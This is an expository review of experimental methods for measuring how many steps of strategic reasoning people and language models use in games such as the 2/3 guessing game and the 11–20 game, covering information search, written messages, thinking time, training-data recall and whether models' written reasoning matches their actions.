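To find out whether beliefs cause choices, an experimenter has to change the beliefs. Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker, in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, did this in a game where one player sends money to another, who may return some of it. They randomly varied the amount returned and told the sender about the variation. If senders then expect more back and also send more, the change in belief probably caused the change in sending, as long as the news affected sending in no other way. The researchers concluded that beliefs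 do affect choices. This supports using beliefs as evidence in general, but it can't show that a particular person's reported belief explains that person's choice.

### Watching what players look up

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, recorded what players looked at before choosing. The computer hid the payoffs, and players could uncover them one at a time, as often as they liked.

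In Safe or Risky, a level-1 player needs only their own payoffs. A level-2 player must also uncover the opponent's payoffs to learn that R is dominant for the opponent. If someone picks Safe without looking at any of the opponent's payoffs, the experimenter can rule out level 2 and above, even though the choice is consistent with those levels.

Looking at the opponent's payoffs is weaker evidence of how a player reasons than not looking at them, because a level-1 player might look out of curiosity and a generous player might look to see what the opponent would earn. The order in which a player looks at payoffs helps show why they looked. A player checking whether R is dominant compares the opponent's payoffs from L and R, whereas a player concerned about fairness compares both players' payoffs from the same outcome.

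The record also has to reflect the player's calculations. According to *Studying Cognition via Information Search*, a set of slides on this research, the experimenters did not let subjects take notes, and subjects did not memorise the payoffs. Subjects who needed a number again therefore had to uncover it again.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people whose searches departed from the pattern equilibrium reasoning suggests also tended to depart from equilibrium in their choices, and that the searches helped predict how. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also made players look up information, in this case the ranges and targets in two-person guessing games. From the searches and guesses, they concluded that most people understood the games and tried to earn as much as possible, but many had too simple a picture of how others would decide. This makes it less likely that the low levels of reasoning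 they found came from confusion about the rules.

#### A bargaining game with hidden amounts

*Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993) describes a bargaining game in which searches are especially informative. Ann proposes a way to divide $5. If Bob refuses, he proposes a division of $2.50, and if Ann refuses that, she proposes a division of $1.25.

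In the last round, Ann can keep almost all of the $1.25, so in the second round Bob must offer her $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. Ann should foresee this and offer him $1.25 at the start, keeping $3.75. Someone who works backwards this way has to look at the amounts for the later rounds before making the first offer.

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues found that people offered much more than the equilibrium amount. They then replaced the opponents with computers that players knew would follow the equilibrium, and finally taught players to work backwards.

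| Opponent | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Another person | $2.11 |
| A computer | $1.84 |
| A computer, after instruction in working backwards | $1.22 |

Offers fell by only 27 cents when players faced a computer, to which they had no reason to be generous. Instruction lowered offers by another 62 cents. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited calculation explains most of the gap between $2.11 and $1.25, and fairness some of it. The 27 cents probably overstate the effect of fairness alone, because a computer following the equilibrium won't refuse a low offer out of anger, as a person might.

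The offers alone don't rule out that instructed players did what they thought the experimenter wanted. But before any instruction, people had not looked at the amounts in the order, or for the length of time, that working backwards requires. This is direct evidence that most of them were not doing the calculation. Ability also did not fully explain the offers. When players trained to work backwards bargained with untrained ones, Johnson and colleagues found that offers were halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11, at about $1.68.

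#### Hidden payoffs and eye tracking

Hiding payoffs may make people reason less, because uncovering the opponent's payoffs takes effort. An experimenter can check this by giving a second group the same games with all payoffs visible and seeing whether the two groups choose differently.

Eye tracking largely removes this nuisance because all the numbers stay on the screen. Chen, Huang and Wang used it in a guessing game played on a two-dimensional map, where each player aimed for a point a set distance from the opponent's location. Each step of reasoning corresponds to a place on the map, and a player who follows the steps may look at those places in turn. For more than half of the players, the same level of reasoning fitted both their eye movements and their final choice.

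For the rest, the two sources led to different conclusions, and it isn't obvious which to prefer. People can look at a number without using it or think about a place without looking at it.

### Messages to a team partner

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, put players of a guessing game into teams of two. Each player suggested a number and wrote their partner one message justifying it. Both then made a final decision, and one of the two decisions, picked at random, counted for the team. A player who wanted the team to win therefore had a reason to explain their suggestion convincingly.

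The messages can reveal a player's anchor, which often can't be inferred from the guess alone. If a player writes that most people will average 50, that a clever opponent will therefore say 33, and that the team should say 22, the anchor is 50 and the guess is level 2.

Burchardi and Penczynski found that the average starting point did not differ significantly from 50, and that almost 60 percent of the players above level 0 started from exactly 50. This supports the usual anchor much better than the bunching of guesses does. But around 40 percent started somewhere else, so an experimenter who assumes 50 for everyone may assign some of them the wrong level.

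They also estimated that around a third of participants were not reasoning strategically at all. Crawford and colleagues' survey, based mostly on choices, had found few or no level-0 players. Both findings could fit the evidence behind them, because someone who picks 33 as a lucky number is classified as level 1 unless the experimenter also sees the player's message.

Writing a justification may prompt a player to think of another step. Researchers could test whether this happens on average by comparing the suggested numbers with guesses from people who don't have to explain themselves. That comparison would not show whether a player's stated reason was the real one. Someone who picked a lucky number might invent an argument to sound convincing, and someone who reasoned four steps might describe only two so that the partner could follow. Researchers must also interpret the text to assign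 a level. Similar doubts apply to the reasoning that language models write out before answering.

A player's message is better evidence of where their reasoning started than of how far it could have gone, because players have little reason to misstate their starting point.

### Choices that change over time

In *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015) recorded what people would have chosen at every moment while they were thinking. Eight students had already played the 2/3 guessing game with whole numbers from 1 to 100. New subjects won $10 if their number was closer to two thirds of the eight students' average than the students' own numbers were.

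In the main version, 60 people had three minutes to choose a number and could change it as often as they liked. The computer then picked one second at random, and only the number selected at that second counted. Players therefore had a reason to enter a guess quickly and to change it as soon as they thought of a better one.

Three of these players ended on 33, so their final choices would all count as level 1, but they reached that number by very different paths. To find out who understood the game, Agranov and colleagues looked for weakly dominated choices, which in this game are numbers above 64. They classified anyone who made such a choice after the first 40 seconds as naive.

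By this test, 46.7 percent of the players were naive. Only five people made a final choice above 64, so final choices alone would have missed most of the naive players. Naive players' choices averaged 51.6 over the three minutes, close to the usual anchor of 50. They changed their number 51 times on average, while the other players changed theirs 9 times and chose lower numbers as time passed.

Some of the naive players may have understood the game and clicked around out of boredom. Each second had a 1 in 180 chance of counting, so a bad choice for one second cost at most about 6 cents on average. The researchers acknowledge that the stakes at any moment were small.

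They tested whether the method changed people's choices by giving two other groups either 30 or 180 seconds and counting only the final number.

| Time | Average when a random second counts | Average when only the final number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| 180 seconds | 36.7 | 36.4 |

The groups had the same median at both moments, 42 at one and 33 at the other, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the distributions. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points in the averages, but there is no sign of a large distortion. The match is also evidence against widespread fidgeting at those two moments, though it can't rule out fidgeting between them.

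### Thinking time

If each step of reasoning takes time, a player who requests 17 in the 11–20 game after a long pause is more likely to have worked through the steps than one who requests it immediately. Timing a choice is unlikely to change it, because timing requires no extra questions or hidden payoffs.

Gill and Rosokha cite Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2021) for the finding that players at higher levels think for longer. This held in both the guessing game and the 11–20 game. But in versions of the 11–20 game with larger rewards, people made deeper choices in less time. This is probably because people decide faster when one option is clearly better than another, so larger rewards shorten each step even as they encourage more steps. An experimenter therefore can't infer the number of steps from thinking time without knowing how long a step takes at those stakes.

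Thinking times are more useful for checking whether an assigned level of reasoning is plausible. In one of Goeree, Louis and Zhang's variants of the 11–20 game, the usual method assigns people improbably high levels. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier tried a similar version, and thinking times suggested that some apparently deep choices had not taken the extra effort their level implied.

Long thinking times can also reflect confusion. In repeated guessing games, people who thought for longer on average won more rounds. But Gill and Prowse found that when someone thought for longer than they normally would in the same kind of situation, they won less often and earned less, because they tended to move away from the equilibrium. A slow choice may therefore come from a careful player or a confused one. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how long that player usually takes.

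## Measuring depth in language models

Language models are convenient subjects for these experiments because they can play the same game a hundred times with no memory of earlier plays, and they often write out their reasoning before answering. But their training text probably includes many of the published papers on these games. A model that guesses 22 in the 2/3 guessing game may have reasoned two steps, or it may have reproduced a sensible guess from its training text. A human subject who had read Nagel's paper would pose the same problem, but experimenters can usually find people who haven't.

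An action that looks deep may also come from recall, as well as from the player's utility, beliefs or errors. Repeating a published game doesn't rule out recall, because a model can recall the same answer every time.

### Estimates from published games

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2024) had six language models play Nagel's guessing game, Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 16 two-person guessing games and the 11–20 game, 100 times each. Three were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. The table shows the average number of reasoning steps under a cognitive hierarchy model, with the reasoning models marked R.

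| Player | Guessing game, *p* = 2/3 | Guessing game, *p* = 4/3 | Two-person guessing games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0 | – | 0.91 |
| o1-preview (R) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (R) | 4.00 | 0 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (R) | 2.46 | 0 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

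GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have no depth estimate for the two-person games because they could not work out a best response there even when given the opponent's guess.

These estimates are rough. The estimate for people in the 2/3 game is zero, even though many guesses in Nagel's data, on which it is based, clustered around one and two steps. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude 4 Sonnet in the same game runs from 0 to 4.23. Still, the differences between games are too large to ignore. The model o1-preview appears to reason much more deeply than people in the 2/3 game and much less deeply than people in the 11–20 game, where each step only requires subtracting 1. In the 11–20 game, it may have expected its opponents to reason very little, or preferred the certain payment for requesting 20.

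The two-person guessing games are probably the best measure of the three, because a player's guesses across all 16 games distinguish the levels well. They are also less common in the literature.

Kader and Lee also tried Nagel's game with only two players and estimated 7.09 steps for o1-preview. This number means little, because they used the same formula as for a large group, where a guess near 0 counts as many steps. With two players, a guess of 0 takes only one step.

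### Signs of recall

All six models did much worse when the multiplier was 4/3 instead of 2/3. With a multiplier of 4/3, a level-1 player guesses 66.7, a level-2 player guesses 88.9, and anyone deeper guesses 100. The reasoning is the same except that the guesses go up instead of down, and the models had correctly answered questions about the rules and best responses. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had trained mostly on versions in which the guesses go down.

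Every model's estimate also fell when the multiplier was 1/2, with GPT-4's dropping from 2.39 to 0.56. Each step of reasoning still lowers the guess in that version, so direction can't be the whole explanation. The drop would make sense if the models knew the 2/3 version best. But part of it may come from how steps are counted, since a guess of 12.5 counts as two steps at 1/2 and more than three at 2/3.

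A fall in performance on an altered game is ambiguous, because the altered game may be harder. If a model gives the old answer after the right answer has changed, that is stronger evidence that it is recalling an answer rather than working it out. For example, if an experimenter changes the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating is dominant, a model that compares the payoffs will cooperate, whereas one that recalls the usual advice will defect.

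Zhang and Sarkar report that models' performance dropped dramatically when Nie and colleagues (2026) replaced named games with randomly generated payoff tables. They also describe a study in which Georgousis and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs of familiar games and found that models kept playing the standard strategy after the equilibrium had moved. The second result is hard to explain unless the models were recalling that strategy, but it doesn't show how much models rely on recall in other games.

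Other researchers have tried to prevent recall by disguising the game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, reworded the instructions of a guessing game so that models would rely less on published analyses. They used the two-player version, as did *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025), partly because models have probably seen the larger version more often. This makes it easier to tell reasoning from recall, but it brings back another ambiguity, because players who reason to different depths can make the same choice in the two-player version.

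### Games that do not separate depths

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated the reasoning depth of 22 language models in 13 games, with 30 plays of each. Their model of play has two unknowns, the average number of reasoning steps *τ* and a scaling factor *γ*. A step-*k* player chooses with precision *γ* × *k*, so they assume that deeper players are also more careful. They estimated *τ* and *γ* separately for every game.

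Observed play cannot pin down *τ* in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper's example of one type of game. Step-0 players defect half the time and everyone else leans towards defecting, so we can observe only how often a model defects. Suppose it defects 80 percent of the time. If *γ* is very large, everyone above step 0 always defects, and the share of defections is 1 − ½e^(−*τ*), which gives a *τ* of 0.92. But any larger *τ* fits equally well with some smaller *γ*, so the identified set for *τ* is 0.92 or more, however many times the model plays.

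The estimates also vary widely between games. The model o1-preview scored 4.74 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 and 2.72, respectively. A model that cooperates because it puts weight on the other player's payoff would get a low score in a Prisoner's Dilemma, however deeply it reasoned. In one coordination game, six models have the same estimate, 4.225. Jia and colleagues explain that such ties occur when models consistently reach the best strategy, so this number probably reflects consistency more than a count of steps. They also used a game from earlier research because it distinguishes levels better, and in that game 17 models scored higher than people.

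*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used 15 small games, four of them classics and the rest randomly generated. Average reasoning levels for six models ranged from 0.66 to 1.13. Predicted play at levels 3 and 4 was nearly identical, which Liu and colleagues take as a reason not to consider higher levels. But in games with only two or three actions, higher levels soon have no new actions to choose, so the same result would appear even if the models reasoned more deeply. The estimates also depend on the theory used. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average of the six under a level-*k* model, at 1.13, but only 0.75 under a cognitive hierarchy model.

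Liu and colleagues say that their classic games avoid leakage from training data because each is a class of games rather than a specific instance. But their Prisoner's Dilemma uses the standard textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their randomly generated games are less vulnerable to leakage.

In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that models retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the category of game instead of working one out. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models in a guessing game and in a public goods game, in which each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but did not cut their contributions when told that a round was the last.

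This is consistent with retrieval, because the models responded to the type of game but not to their position in it. It is also consistent with generosity. Keeping every token is dominant in a single round for a player who cares only about their own tokens, so a player who contributes in the last round may want the others to have more. Teo also cites Affonso (2026), in which 25 models did defect in the last round of finite games, so the result may not extend beyond this one family of fairly small models.

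Most of these studies do not test the full abilities of current systems. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, notes that research on strategic behaviour has typically used plain models that follow a script, without added reasoning methods or tools.

### Telling a model how deep its opponent is

Zhang and Sarkar tried to deal with recall and with coinciding levels together. They tested four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in Ring 11–20 and three altered versions of published games:

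- In the modified 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less. The levels request 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- In the all-pay auction, players bid 0 to 10 and both pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6. The levels bid 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
- In the Nash demand game, players demand 1 to 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80 percent of its amount and the higher earns nothing. The levels demand 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 11, and then 9.

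In one condition, the prompt described an opponent at a level from 0 to 9. The correct reply is one level higher, so the target depths ran from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of actions that were exactly correct and, in brackets, the percentage within one level of the target.

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 (99.0) | 54.0 (100) | 49.0 (91.0) | 41.1 (97.8) |
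| Qwen 3.6 | 91.0 (95.5) | 92.5 (100) | 83.5 (94.0) | 86.0 (98.3) |
| Gemma 4 | 88.5 (96.5) | 87.5 (95.5) | 88.0 (89.5) | 71.1 (80.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 (99.5) | 91.0 (100) | 86.5 (89.0) | 86.7 (89.4) |

Three of the models could usually carry out as many steps as the description required. In the first three games, a model could also reach most levels by spotting the pattern and extending it. This is harder in Ring 11–20 because its sequence jumps, and Qwen and DeepSeek did about as well there as elsewhere. Most of the percentages come from 200 trials, but those trials are 20 repeats of the same ten prompts, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 200 different prompts.

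Sonnet's errors look consistent, since it usually played one level too low when the target was above level 4. A player who got targets 1 to 4 right and fell one level short on the other six would match the target exactly 40 percent of the time and come within one level 100 percent of the time. Sonnet's rates in the modified 11–20 game were close to these, at 49 and 99 percent.

The prompt's wording changes at the same point. Up to target 4, it describes the opponent with phrases such as "a basic strategic thinker". From target 5 on, it gives the opponent's level as a number. Sonnet may have taken that number as its own level instead of the opponent's. That would be a misreading, not a limit on its reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of wording from that of depth.

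This condition measures whether a model can carry out a given number of steps, not how many it takes without a description of the opponent. In the earlier terms, the prompt sets *b*, the depth the player expects of the opponent, and the results show whether *c*, the most steps the player can carry out, is large enough. A model could pass at target 10 and still play at level 1 against an opponent the prompt doesn't describe. An experimenter could use the same games without describing the opponent, but would then have to find out what the model expects naive players to do.

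### Inferring depth from past play

In the other condition, the prompt said nothing about the opponent's level. The model could instead look up 30 of the opponent's past actions, which Zhang and Sarkar generated by logit choice after rescaling the payoffs. With the least noisy histories, at *λ* = 10, the results were:

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
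| Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 (81.0) | 14.0 (86.0) | 2.0 (6.0) | 61.1 (61.1) |
| Qwen 3.6 | 90.5 (90.5) | 10.0 (80.0) | 1.0 (1.0) | 64.4 (64.4) |
| Gemma 4 | 90.0 (90.0) | 14.0 (77.5) | 2.5 (4.0) | 65.6 (71.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 80.5 (90.5) | 18.0 (89.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 55.0 (56.1) |

Accuracy in the Nash demand game fell to 2.5 percent or less for every model. Much of the fall may be due to the scoring, so it doesn't establish that models can't infer an opponent's depth from how they play.

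An action counts as correct if it is the best reply to an opponent who plays their level exactly. The histories, however, include the opponent's errors, and the prompt asks the model to maximise its payoff. A model that takes the errors into account should often do something else. The formula that generated the histories implies these payoffs against a level-1 opponent:

| Game | Past actions that match the opponent's level | Action scored as correct | Most profitable action |
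|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 96% | 66 (earns 89.0) | 66 (earns 89.0) |
| All-pay auction | 67% | 2 (earns 7.4) | 3 (earns 8.1) |
| Nash demand | 41% | 18 (earns 5.9) | 15 (earns 10.5) |

In the Nash demand game, an opponent who demands slightly less loses little, so the opponent's past demands are spread over many numbers. A player who demands 18 then usually gets nothing. Demanding 15 is much better, but it counts as level 5 under the scoring.

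For the auction, the same calculation gives scores close to those of the models. Against opponents at levels 1 to 8, the most profitable bid is one higher than the bid scored as correct. The two bids are the same against a level-9 opponent and far apart against a level-0 opponent, who bids at random here. A player who always made the most profitable bid would therefore score 10 percent for exact matches and 90 percent for bids within one level. The models scored 10 to 18 percent for exact matches and 77.5 to 89.5 percent within one level.

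Another apparent failure has a similar explanation. At target 10 in the modified 11–20 game, a request of 70 earns 70 for certain, while the supposedly correct request of 50 earns an average of about 68.3 once the opponent's errors are included. The models had identified the opponent's level almost exactly, and they requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 action, but it was also the better choice on average.

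These calculations show that a low score here is poor evidence of shallow reasoning, because a player who understood the opponent perfectly would also score low. They don't prove that the models reasoned this way.

### Stated depth and acted depth

Zhang and Sarkar also compared what the models wrote with what they did. Suppose a model playing the modified 11–20 game writes that it expects the opponent to request 60, which is level 5. Its stated depth is then 6, one more than the opponent's. If it requests 58, its acted depth is also 6.

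When the prompt described the opponent, stated and acted depth were almost the same at every target. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the stated depths from the written reasoning without seeing the target or the submitted action. It had to support each one with an exact quotation, which limits interpretation. Zhang and Sarkar treat the agreement as an upper estimate because the comparison leaves out trials where either depth was unclear.

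The written reasoning also helps show where the errors came from. A model facing a level-5 opponent should write 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60 and then request 58. It could go wrong by miscalculating one of the replies or by stopping too early. Sonnet calculated each reply correctly but stopped too early. The final request alone could not have shown this, because either mistake could produce a request of 60.

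#### Whether the reasoning produced the action

A model's written reasoning can match its action without having caused it. The model could choose 58 first and then write an argument for it. If the game has been published, the model could also recall a well-argued solution along with its answer.

There is evidence of this kind of mismatch outside games. Zhang and Sarkar report that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often act on features of a prompt that their explanations never mention, or explain answers they had already reached. Zhang and Sarkar also cite other researchers who argue that the written steps are not an account of the computation at all.

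Csaba, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reason to Play* that some models, after winning a level of a single-player video game, repeated exactly the same route on the next attempt, even when their written reasoning had mentioned a shorter one. This was less common in larger Qwen 3.5 models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. These games have no opponent to reason about, but the result shows that a model can write down a better plan and not follow it.

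Writing out their reasoning seems to change what models choose. When Jia and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, the estimated depth for Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game and fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game. These estimates are unreliable as counts of steps, but such large changes suggest that the request changed the model's choices. A measurement that relies on written reasoning may therefore not show how deeply a model reasons when it answers immediately.

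Zhang and Sarkar looked at statements that the opponent is thinking about what the model will do. When models had to infer depth from past play, each was more accurate in trials where it wrote such a statement. Sonnet's accuracy was 40.3 percent with one and 19.3 percent without. But Sonnet wrote one in only 6 percent of trials, compared with 65.7 percent for DeepSeek, and its overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at about 21 percent against DeepSeek's 18. The statements may help, or they may simply appear more often in easier trials.

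A more direct test would be to edit the model's reasoning before it acts. If the experimenter changed the expected request from 60 to 64 and the model then requested 62 instead of 58, its action would depend on the stated belief. If it still requested 58, the stated depth would be weak evidence of how the model had reached its choice.
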